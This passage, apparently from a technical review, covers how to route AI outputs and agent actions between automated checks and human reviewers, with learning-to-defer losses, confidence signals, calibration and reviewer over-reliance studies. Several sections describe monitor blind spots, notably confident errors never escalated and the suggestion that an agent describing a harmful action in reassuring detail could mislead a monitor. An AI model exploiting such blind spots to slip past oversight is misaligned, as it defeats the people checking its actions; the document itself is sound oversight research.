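where $\ell$ is a penalty for being wrong. In words, the system pays the model's penalty on items the model keeps and the person's penalty on items it passes on. Training cannot change the person, so it can lower the human part of the bill only by choosing better items to pass on.

The researchers tested this on records of criminal defendants and patients, using models with extra information to simulate human decision-makers. For the defendants, the extra information was whether the person had gone on to commit a violent crime, which partly reveals the outcome being predicted. To imitate inconsistency, the researchers flipped 30% of the simulated person's decisions about defendants below the average age. The trained system learned to refer more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones to the simulated person, and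 the best versions were more accurate than either the model or the simulated person alone. Real reviewers' weaknesses are unlikely to depend so neatly on one trait.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, started from the quantity most teams care about, the error rate of the whole system. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $m$ the human's answer, and $r(x)$ is 1 for a deferred item and 0 otherwise, that rate is

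$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\,(1-r(x)) + \mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,r(x)\big].$$

$\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule defers to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the classifier to be right. This is the same as the expected-gain rule when harms are equal and reviews are free.

Training on a raw count of errors is impractical because small changes to a network usually leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and minimise

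$$-\log p_y(x) - \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true answer and $p_{\text{defer}}(x)$ the probability it gives to deferring. When the person got a training item wrong, only the true answer earns credit. When the person got it right, deferring earns credit too, so the two options compete.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best rule. The loss used by Madras and colleagues has no such guarantee. In a test on images, a system trained with a version of it learned never to defer, because the classifier's penalty on its training data shrank towards zero while the simulated expert's stayed the same. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the newer loss and others in its family can also miss a perfect combination of classifier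 and router, even when the chosen type of model contains one.

The method needs items that each have a true answer and a human verdict. Human verdicts are expensive, so Mozannar and Sontag also tested it with few of them. They had labels from about fifty people for each of 5,000 small photographs, and 50,000 more photographs with no human labels. They trained a helper model to predict where people err and used its predictions in place of the missing verdicts. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for an average person. A simpler method, which trains separate models of the classifier's and the person's reliability and picks whichever is predicted to be more reliable, scored 95.1%. However, the first system sent 48% of the images to people and the simpler one sent 21%, so the comparison was not made at an equal review budget.

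Training everything together lets the classifier neglect the items people handle well and concentrate on the rest, which is useful when the classifier is small. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that this also makes the system fragile, because the classifier will be at its worst on the items it has to take over when reviewers are away. A team that uses a purchased language model as its automated check usually can't retrain it around its reviewers. The team can still estimate $a(x)$, usually starting from the check's confidence scores, estimate $h(x)$ separately, and subtract.

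### More effort on fewer cases

So far each item has had one review or none. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, let the amount of human effort vary. They divide the items into a set $S$ that the machine handles alone and a set $T$ that goes to people, and give item $x$ in $T$ an effort of $k_x$ units, such as minutes or second opinions. With a total budget of $B$ units, the problem is

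$$\min \sum_{x\in S} e_A(x) + \sum_{x\in T} e_H(x,k_x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x\in T} k_x \le B,$$

where $e_A(x)$ is the machine's expected error on the item and $e_H(x,k)$ is the human error after $k$ units of effort. Automating an easy item saves a review, which the team can spend on a harder one.

The researchers tested this on retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm alone had an error rate of 4%. The researchers also trained two models, one to predict where the algorithm would err and one to predict where doctors would. They automated the images on which the algorithm had the greatest advantage and divided the doctors' gradings among the rest. This lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right on only about 5% of the images.

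Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both full automation and full human review here, though by a smaller margin. Unlike the reviewers in group X, these doctors did well enough on the uncertain images to be worth consulting.

Raghu and colleagues also ranked the images by true error rates, which no hospital would have, and got much better results than with predicted rates. This suggests that predicting more accurately who will err could help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

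With a larger budget of 1,500 reviews, the team in the invented example could also assign three reviewers to each Y item and take the majority answer. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 98.2% of the time, and the gain would rise from 60 correct answers to 91. The first 500 reviews add 0.12 correct answers each, while the other 1,000 add only 0.03 each. Those additional reviews would add even less if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

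### Limits on each reviewer

Reviewers on a team have different skills and working hours. If one reviewer is better than the others at everything, a rule that considers items one at a time sends that person the whole queue.

Assigning each item in queue order to the best reviewer still free avoids this but can waste skill. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one item. On the first item, Ana is right with probability 0.95 and Ben with 0.90. On the second, Ana is right with probability 0.90 and Ben with 0.60. Giving Ana the first item leaves Ben with the second, for an expected 1.55 correct answers. Swapping the assignments gives 1.80.

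Alves and colleagues assign the whole batch of cases at once. Their system combines a classifier, a model that predicts whether a given analyst will be right on a given case, and a solver that allocates the cases within each person's capacity. The model of the analysts needs only one analyst's verdict per training case, while earlier methods required every analyst to label every case. The solver uses each person's capacity at the time of assignment, so the team doesn't have to retrain anything when someone is ill.

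The system was tested on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications, using nine simulated analysts and six combinations of alert rate and error cost. Misclassification costs fell by 8.4% on average, and the system clearly beat the earlier method in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random. Its model of the analysts had an AUROC below 0.5 in that setting, so it ranked their right and wrong decisions worse than chance. Because the analysts had to handle nine-tenths of the alerts, the test is good evidence about matching cases to people but weak evidence about choosing a few cases from many.

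### Errors that a review can repair

Finding an error is only useful if the reviewer can do something about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI-written answers by

$$\frac{\text{risk of error} \times \text{ease of repair} \times \text{impact}}{\text{cost of review}}.$$

A mildly suspicious number that a reviewer can correct from the cited table may deserve review before a very suspicious claim that nobody can settle from the evidence.

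The rule was tested on 720 answers built from public financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained a planted error, such as a changed number, a reversed direction or an exaggerated scope. With room for 144 reviews, a queue ordered by risk alone and a queue ordered by the full formula both consisted almost entirely of wrong answers. But reviewers could use the available evidence to repair only about 43 of the errors in the risk queue, compared with about 102 in the formula queue. After repairs, 88.1% of all the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the full formula.

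The new queue reached these figures by favouring errors that were easy to repair. In one run, it left every exaggerated claim of scope unread, and its unread errors were more serious on average than the risk queue's. No human reviewers took part, and fixed rules determined which errors counted as repaired. The researchers set the ease-of-repair scores by hand, and when they raised the ratings behind those scores by 0.2 for every type of error, the new queue's advantage disappeared.

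The formula also has no term for override risk. Risk multiplied by ease of repair is roughly the opportunity. If human and machine errors were independent in the three-group example, the opportunity would be 22.5% in X and 18.4% in Y, so ranking groups by opportunity would still send X to review and lose 25 correct answers. Repairability also matters less when monitoring an agent's actions, since a reviewer can block a bad command without knowing how to fix it.

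### Asking about part of a case

A reviewer may not need to judge the whole item. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide a case into factors, let an AI model score all of them, and ask a person about only a few. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking about factor $j$ is

$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(H_j^{\perp}),$$

where $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human score that the AI scores cannot predict and $\beta_j$ is how strongly the final outcome depends on it. A question is worth asking when the human answer is both hard to predict and relevant.

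A test of the rule used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. The task was to predict each paper's average reviewer score from ten aspects, such as clarity, novelty and the strength of the evidence. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the prediction was off by about 0.70 points. Adding human judgments on the best three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly lower than the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten without the AI. The results for two other models were within 0.013 of full human review.

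Asking people about the aspects on which they were likely to disagree most with the AI worked much worse than the rule. With two questions, the error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher. Large disagreements can be easy to fix without a person. For example, if a model scores every paper two points too high, subtracting two points is enough.

The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, novelty and significance. A fixed list of those three questions did just as well, so a team might get most of the benefit from a short questionnaire tested against past decisions. The rule never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and the scores hardly varied. Safety teams face the same problem with any factor that is rarely relevant but occasionally decisive. Tan and colleagues recommend always having people judge such factors, which added one question in their data.

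These results probably overstate the method's benefit, because a language model extracted the human judgments from the same old reviews that supplied the scores to be predicted. When the researchers used one person's review to predict the other reviewers' scores, judgments on three aspects still gave 89–95% of the improvement available from all ten. The researchers did not measure time saved, and a reviewer must still read the paper to answer three questions about it.

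### Unknown human accuracy

All these rules depend on an estimate of $h(x)$, and a team usually has much less data on its reviewers than on its automated check. Suppose that in group Y the opportunity is 16% and the override risk is 4%, so reviewers have a 12-point advantage. With 50 paired verdicts, the team's estimate of that advantage would range from about 0 to 24 points. With 200 pairs, the range narrows to about 6 to 18. In group X, where the difference is only 5 points and reviewers often disagree with the check, the team might need around 700 pairs to be confident that reviewers are worse.

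Splitting the traffic into finer groups makes the gain from human review harder to estimate, because each group has less data. A team that compares fifty small groups and picks those with the largest apparent gains will pick some whose gains are due to chance, so it should check the selected groups on fresh cases before it commits its reviewers. Labels are also missing for the kinds of case the team never sends to review, so it learns nothing about human accuracy on them.

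*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best choice when the machine's probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A monitor could use one threshold for actions it classifies as safe and another for those it classifies as harmful.

### Workload and bursts

In the formulas, $h(x)$ is a fixed property of the item, but reviewers' accuracy can fall as their workload grows. Suppose reviewers are right on 92% of Y items when they read 250 a day and on 85% when they read 500. They add 30 correct answers a day at the lighter load and 25 at the heavier one. The best number of reviews can therefore be well below the number people can complete.

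If a router sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's recorded accuracy will drop, and a router trained on those records may wrongly lower its estimate of that analyst's skill. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which keeps the comparison fair and provides new training data. Newer research, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), addresses experts who vary.

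When cases arrive in bursts, most of a review budget that looks sufficient on average can go unused. A team that can read 25 items a day can read 500 in a month of 20 working days, exactly enough for group Y. But if the Y items arrive in two batches of 250, perhaps after updates to a coding agent, and can't wait until the next day, the team reads only 50 of them. The gain falls from 60 correct answers to 6, and the reviewers have none of these items to read on the other 18 days. Alves and colleagues set capacity for each batch of cases because a workload that is balanced over a month may not be balanced every day.

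A fixed confidence threshold works poorly when many items arrive at once, because it sends the same kinds of item to reviewers however long the queue is. Ranking each day's items by gain per minute of review keeps the work within the available hours, but the team must still decide how much review time to use in the morning before it knows what will arrive in the afternoon.

If items can wait for review, $c(x)$ should include the delay. In the standard textbook model of a queue with one server and random arrivals, if a reviewer takes 10 minutes per item on average and is busy half the time, items wait about 10 minutes on average. At 90% busy, the average wait is 90 minutes. A coding agent paused for approval does nothing useful in that time, so a team that wants quick answers has to leave its reviewers some idle time.

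## Signals that the automated check may be wrong

The rules in the previous section compare $a(x)$, the check's chance of being right on an item, with $h(x)$, the reviewer's. A router has to estimate both before anyone reviews the item. Most signals researchers have tried estimate only $a(x)$.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | A request for a confidence figure with the verdict | A number from 0 to 100 | A few extra words of output |
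| Agreement across samples | The same item, run 5 to 50 times | The share of runs that gave the most common verdict | 5 to 50 times the price of one run |
| Entropy over grouped answers | The same runs, with equivalent answers grouped together | A measure of how widely the answers spread | The repeated runs, plus a model to compare the answers |
| Probe on activations | The model's internal values as it finishes an answer | A probability that the answer is right | Labelled answers for training and access to the model's internals, then almost nothing per item |
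| Trained error predictor | Several of the signals above, or the check's reasoning and answer | A probability that the answer is right | Labelled verdicts for training, then at most one more model run per item |

### How the signals work

The model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but its reliability depends on how the team asks for it. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, found that asking models to reason step by step before moderating a post inflated their confidence and made it less calibrated. If the provider reveals the probability of each word in the output, the team can also look up the probability the model assigned to its verdict.

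Agreement between repeated runs can be measured without such access. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. If 31 valid runs out of 50 chose the same rating, the confidence was 0.62.

Entropy is useful when answers are free text. The team first groups answers that mean the same thing and then computes

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

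where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times. If ten answers name one person and ten name another, the entropy is 1 bit. If ten name one person and the other ten all name different people, it is about 2.7 bits. Agreement is 50% in both cases, so it misses the difference. For a yes-or-no verdict, entropy and agreement always rank items in the same order, and a monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe" gains nothing from the extra calculation.

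A *probe* is a small model that reads another model's activations, the internal values that the other model computes while producing an answer. Shi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, was correct, using the activations at the answer's last word. Most teams can't do this with the strongest commercial models because the providers don't release the activations.

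Shi and colleagues also trained an error predictor on only 348 answers. It reads the question, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. On a separate test set, its AUROC within each task averaged 0.73, compared with 0.70 for agreement among five samples, a difference that could easily be chance. But the predictor cost a fifth as much to run, and on two tasks about sabotage and lying it scored 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement. Much of its information came from the model's reasoning, without which its average AUROC fell to 0.59.

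There is room for a better signal. Knowing from the true labels whether the model's other four answers to a question were right made it possible to predict whether the fifth was right with an AUROC of 0.86. No deployed router has those labels, but the result shows that errors depend mostly on the question rather than on chance.

### Rescaling confidence

Raw confidence scores are often too high, and a team can correct them with labelled verdicts. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts each score $s$ into a probability,

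$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}},$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen to match how often the check was right. *Isotonic regression* fits a staircase that can take any shape as long as it never goes down, which makes it more flexible but also easier to overfit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 18 points on average, and Platt scaling reduced the gap to about 5.

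Rescaling confidence scores may do nothing for a router. Suppose a check gives 99% confidence to 100 verdicts and gets 72 right, and gives 95% to another 100 and gets 68 right. Both figures are 27 points too high. Rescaling them to 72% and 68% makes the calibration perfect, but the same 100 verdicts stay at the bottom of the ranking and the AUROC stays at 0.52. A team that reads the bottom 100 will find 32 errors, compared with an expected 30 from a random pick.

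Platt scaling with a rising curve never changes the order of the scores, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. Fitting a separate curve for each task can change how items from different tasks rank against each other, which helps if the check is overconfident on one kind of item and underconfident on another. A single curve can hide this problem. When Shi and colleagues fitted one across all their tasks, the overall calibration error fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual tasks stayed at 0.14 to 0.18.

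### Three attempts at routing

Jain and colleagues accepted their automated rater's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the human committee's answer. On the 280 sentences it decided, the committee was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the automated rater. This added about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The study's totals imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, where the machine was confident, it was right about 92% of the time and the committees about 82%. The router worked because the machine's accuracy was 32 points lower on the uncertain sentences, while the committees' accuracy was only 11 points lower.

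The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the machine alone, and the combined accuracy rose to 90.3% in a later round with more practised raters.

Xu and colleagues tried similar rules on their more varied questions and gained 0.4 percentage points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four of the 952 questions. They estimated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, barely above the 5% chance of a positive result if there were no effect.

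Low confidence did not help their router find questions that people could answer. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident for each type of task, it scored 37.7% and the committees scored 35.2%. As with group X in the previous section, the check was uncertain and the reviewers were no better. It was therefore sensible that the fitted rules left 93–99% of all questions with the machine.

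On the deception transcripts, confidence was useless for ranking. None of the 39 confidence scores that Xu and colleagues computed had an AUROC above 0.53. The evidence about agreement and entropy is thin because they had repeated answers for only 30 of the 306 transcripts, but the averaged confidence score covered all 306 and had an AUROC of only 0.51, which rescaling cannot fix.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, signal, rescaling method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, human or AI. The models' stated confidence ranked their errors better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. But people were not reliably better on the questions a model was likely to get wrong. Among questions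 where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and only one source was right, people were right on 33 cultural knowledge questions and Sonnet on 17, but on reasoning puzzles people were right on 11 and Sonnet on 17.

Averaging over combinations slightly understates the result. With all 3,163 test questions pooled, a simple rule that took the answer from the more self-consistent source beat Sonnet by 0.9 points, while an oracle would have beaten Sonnet by 12 points.

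Nearly all of that net gain came from questions about facts and cultural knowledge. Three of the four extra correct answers in the study by Xu and colleagues also came from factual questions, and Jain and colleagues used only sentences that made factual claims. This is probably the main reason the first study succeeded. Its reviewers could look up the answers when the machine's confidence was low. The confidence score came from 50 runs on a single kind of task, and the threshold only had to suit that task. The later studies mixed in puzzles, preferences and deception, where the same level of confidence meant different things for different tasks and people often struggled too.

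Probes and trained predictors that used signals from inside Qwen3.5-9B did not reliably choose between the human and automated answers. They beat the better single source on some datasets and fell short on others, and the largest improvement was under four points. Some learned little more than which source was usually better. One trained predictor chose the human answer on 96% of the household-robot questions and got only four more right, out of 511, than humans alone.

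The expected-gain rule also requires an estimate of human accuracy, and the signals for that are even weaker. Agreement within the human committees predicted whether the committee was right with an AUROC of 0.64, but a team can measure agreement only after paying for the reviews. Shi and colleagues trained a model to predict human correctness in advance, and its AUROC was 0.61.

### Predicting errors in content moderation

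Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the brand-safety company Zefr, used a simple weighted sum of several weak signals to estimate the chance that a moderating model's verdict was right. The signals came from the model's answer ("yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition"), the probabilities behind that answer, and the model's stated confidence.

For text posts moderated by GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC rose from 0.84 with the best single signal to 0.93. For videos, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.84 to 0.89, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 0.75 to 0.68. The two "inconclusive" answers can also help route cases, since those with missing evidence need an experienced reviewer and those with an unclear definition need someone to change the policy.

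To set the threshold, the researchers minimised

$$C = c_{\text{mis}}M + (c_{\text{rev}}-c_{\text{mis}})K + c_{\text{rev}}U,$$

where $M$ is the number of errors the router misses, $K$ the number it sends to review, and $U$ the number of correct verdicts it sends to review unnecessarily. An undetected error costs $c_{\text{mis}}$ and a review costs $c_{\text{rev}}$, which they set at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. On the text posts, the new router cut reviews from 331 to 148 and lowered this cost by 71%, from \$132 to \$38.

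The 71% is too high because the formula counts missed errors as losses and also counts caught errors as gains. If missing an error is a loss of 1 unit and catching it is a loss of 0.64, catching it saves 0.36. The formula treats catching it as a gain of 0.36, which raises the saving to 1.36.

Calculated from the published figures, the cost of reviews plus missed errors falls from roughly \$220 to \$120, or about 45%. Trusting every verdict would have cost \$127, so the new router is much better than the old one but only slightly cheaper than having no reviewers. The small saving is unsurprising at these prices, because Chow's rule would send a verdict to review only if it had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

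### Escalation between language-model judges

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) attach a statistical guarantee to a confidence threshold. A cheap model judges which of two answers people would prefer. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The researchers estimate confidence by prompting the model to imitate several annotators and measuring how much the imitations agree. They then use human-labeled cases to set a threshold for each model.

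The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an accepted risk $\delta$ of missing it. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled cases, the accepted verdicts will agree with human preferences at least 90% of the time. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, the system guaranteed 80% agreement while still judging almost 80% of the cases.

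That guarantee applies only to the average accepted verdict, on cases drawn from the same source as the labelled ones. It does not extend to any particular kind of case, to new traffic that looks different, or to cases the system declines to judge. It is also a guarantee of agreement with people, who may be wrong. For a monitor, the biggest weakness is that the guarantee is an average, because when harm is rare, a monitor that approves everything with high confidence meets almost any target.

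A more recent test uses JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence met a threshold set before the test. Otherwise they sent the pair of answers to OpenAI's GPT-6, whose fee per judgment is 277 times higher. Of 1,610 pairs, 31% went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

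They then ran the procedure live on 570 pairs from two harder sources, where JEV alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. They had set the thresholds on 100 labelled pairs from each source, using a cautious estimate of accuracy rather than their best guess. In their simulations with about 100 labels, this precaution cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

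Escalation worked better here than in the human studies largely because the difficult cases went to GPT-6, which was at least roughly as good as JEV on nearly every kind of item and had its greatest advantage where JEV was uncertain. Under those conditions, knowing when the first judge is likely to fail is enough to decide which cases to escalate. A human reviewer has no such general advantage, so a team can't assume that thresholds for escalating from one model to another will also work for escalating from a model to a person.

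### Confident errors

A router that uses only the check's confidence never sends a confident mistake to a reviewer. This is the most serious weakness of all the methods above, even the successful ones. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built made about 236 errors. Around 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences, so the other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences that no one would have reviewed.

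More samples would not necessarily help, because repeated runs reveal inconsistent errors, but a model that lacks a fact or misreads a policy tends to make the same mistake every time. On the sabotage transcripts, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer in all five runs on 62% of items, and agreement between runs predicted its errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. The trained predictor reached 0.67, which suggests that a model's reasoning can contain signs of error even when its verdict never changes.

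In tests by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's answers were unanimous but wrong on 39 unsafe household-robot tasks that the human committees correctly refused. The router kept Sonnet's answer each time because it favoured the model over the committee when both were equally confident. The same happened with Gemini on 18 tasks. GPT-5-mini's confidence also stayed high on the sabotage transcripts, where it was wrong about 40% of the time, although some of those errors may come from the labels' odd definition of deception.

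Confident errors may be especially common when someone is trying to cause them. Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. JEV scored 13.5 points below GPT-6, and its confidence was less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.84 when the styles matched. An agent that described a harmful action in reassuring detail might have a similar effect on a monitor. On natural prose with no reference text to check against, every language-model judge in the study was confident, but accuracy was close to chance.

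A second model may not catch these mistakes either. Li and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three inexpensive language-model judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

Raising the threshold to include confident verdicts quickly uses up the review budget. JEV was right on 94.7% of the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, so a reviewer would read about 19 of them to find one error. The reviewer would also have to be right more than 94.7% of the time to improve accuracy. In the fact-checking study, sending all 1,638 confident sentences to the committees would have corrected some of the 125 errors but lowered accuracy on those sentences by about ten points. A team that cares mainly about missed harm could accept the lower accuracy, but it would need a way to choose which confident verdicts to review.

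### Routing by content

A router can select cases for human review by type instead of by the check's confidence. In principle, this can send the check's confident errors to human review, since a rule such as "people review every request for personal information" applies however confident the check is. It also takes little compute, because the router can decide before the check has run.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-5.4-mini apply the written rules described earlier to each question and choose a source. With Sonnet as the automated rater, this router captured 191 human corrections that the agreement-based router missed, and missed only 26 that the other captured. But it also replaced more of Sonnet's correct answers with wrong human ones.

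The balance between corrections and new errors varied by task. In the main test, where GPT-5.4-mini also supplied the machine's answers, content routing scored 4.6 points higher than the machine alone on detecting deceptive messages, but 7 points lower than always using the committees. On cultural knowledge, it scored 6.9 points lower than the machine alone.

Written rules can also be hard to apply consistently. When the researchers added eight worked examples to the prompt, the router changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. With one version of the prompt, it classed the same puzzles as careful step-by-step work, which the rules assigned to people. With the other, it classed them as formal reasoning, which the rules assigned to the machine.

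Content routing also missed most of the confident errors that matter for safety. On the household-robot, deception and sabotage tasks, the agreement-based router and both versions of the content router all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, the figure was only 3–4%. The content router's rules left most long agent transcripts to the automated check by default, because people in the earlier study had been poor at checking them.

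A team with its own paired verdicts can instead group cases by type, as in the previous section's example, and use confidence to rank cases within the groups where reviewers do better than the check. But the team will detect a group of confident errors only if people have reviewed some of the cases the check was sure about.

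## What reviewers are shown before they decide

Once a router has chosen an item for review, the team has to decide what to show the reviewer with it. The options include the check's verdict, its reasons, its confidence and whatever it looked up. A verdict gives the reviewer a starting point, but a reviewer who adopts every verdict avoids overruling the check when it is right only by also leaving all its mistakes uncorrected.

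*Over-reliance* means accepting a machine's wrong answer that the reviewer would have rejected unaided. One possible cause is treating AI advice as independent of one's own information when both rest on shared evidence, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls correlation neglect. Suppose a reviewer starts from even odds, reads a log and thinks an action is 80% likely to be harmless, then sees that the automated check also puts it at 80%. The reviewer could justifiably raise the estimate to about 94% if the two judgments were independent, but should stay at 80% if both rest on the same reassuring comment in the log.

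### Averages that hide lost corrections

In the invented batch in the opening section, assistance raised reviewers' overall accuracy but halved the number of machine errors they corrected. Such a loss is easier to miss when the check is more accurate, because the items it gets wrong are a smaller share of the total and affect overall accuracy less. Suppose a check is right on 97% of items, and unaided reviewers are right on 90% of those ($q_1$) and 60% of the rest ($q_0$). Their overall accuracy is 89.1%. Showing them the check's verdict then raises $q_1$ to 95% and cuts $q_0$ to 10%. Overall accuracy rises to about 92.5%, but in 10,000 items the reviewers now correct 30 of the machine's errors instead of 180.

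If the reviewer's answer is final and all errors are equally bad, the higher average is an improvement. The lost corrections matter when the team chooses between the two answers afterwards, or when it uses review mainly to catch errors the check missed.

The table shows how reviewers' accuracy changed with assistance in the three studies described earlier. The fact-checking rows come from Jain and colleagues and cover single raters on the 280 sentences where the machine was least confident. The mixed-question rows come from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and cover single raters on 122 low-confidence questions. The oversight rows come from Shi and colleagues and cover committees of three on all 3,957 items. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published totals.

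| Task | What reviewers saw | Overall | Machine right | Machine wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checking | Search results and quotations | 67.3% → 73.3% | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
| Fact-checking | The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 67.3% → 69.8% | 71.3% → 86% | 61.5% → about 45% |
| Mixed questions | Two suggested answers | 28.4% → 38.3% | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% |
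| Mixed questions | Subtasks | 28.4% → 26.3% | 43.5% → 35.8% | 19.3% → 20.5% |
| Oversight | Three suggested answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | about 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Oversight | Subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | about 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

In the bottom row, the committees' average rose by two points, but the opportunity fell from 13.2% of all items to about 8%. An oracle router choosing between the committees and Gemini would have scored about 71% instead of 76.6%.

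### Ten versions of a fact-check

Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output: its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdicts and its confidence.

Only the group that saw search results and quotations, without conclusions, clearly beat the unassisted group, scoring 73.3% against 67.3%. (One of the paper's captions gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown into sentences the machine got right and sentences it got wrong.) Compared with the unassisted group, raters who saw both search results and quotations did better when the machine was right and no worse when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference, at 68.7%.

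Raters who saw the machine's reasoning and verdicts along with the quotations were the most accurate on sentences the machine got right and the least accurate on those it got wrong. Of the roughly 111 sentences the machine got wrong, an average rater would get about 68 right unassisted, about 71 with quotations, and about 50 with quotations, reasoning and verdicts. Raters who saw the overall verdict and a confidence score, but no reasoning, also over-relied on the machine. For raters who saw only the overall verdict, the drop in accuracy on sentences the machine got wrong was too small to distinguish from chance.

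The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. The over-reliance caused by showing reviewers both reasoning and verdicts would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The benefit of showing quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but with nine displays compared against one baseline, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong almost a fifth of the time.

Neither warnings nor bonuses prevented over-reliance. The interface told raters in several places that the output could be misleading and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect. In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. On the cases the machine got wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than those who worked alone.

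Another group saw a short debate made up of two complete fact-checks, one in favor of the sentence's accuracy and one against. These reviewers did not over-rely on the machine, but they scored only 64.9%, and the machine did not help them when it was right. They may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as any other display. This is a weak test of debate because the model had no training in arguing both sides.

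Quotations may help because the machine can reach a wrong verdict from good sources. Software had confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters could use it regardless of the machine's verdict. In monitoring, the equivalent would be to show the reviewer the file a command would delete, or the rule it might break, without the monitor's verdict. The reviewer would still depend on the monitor to select the relevant file or rule.

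Raters were slower with each of the nine displays than when working alone, but quotations can be worth the extra time. On these sentences, raters were more accurate than the machine by 6.8 points when unassisted and by 12.8 points when shown quotations. If the team has more sentences than it can review, showing quotations adds more correct answers per hour than unassisted review, as long as it less than doubles the time per sentence.

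### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the quotation display so that they could use committee answers. The committees were 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences. Using their answers for those sentences and the machine's for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the committees were unassisted and 87.7% for the machine alone.

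Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice. The researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, while the unassisted ratings came from the first round. In a later round, practised raters without assistance scored 74.1% individually on the low-confidence sentences, close to the 75.1% that individuals scored with quotations in the round that reached 91.3% overall. The totals imply that unassisted committees also improved, from 71% to about 78%, even though each sentence received fewer votes.

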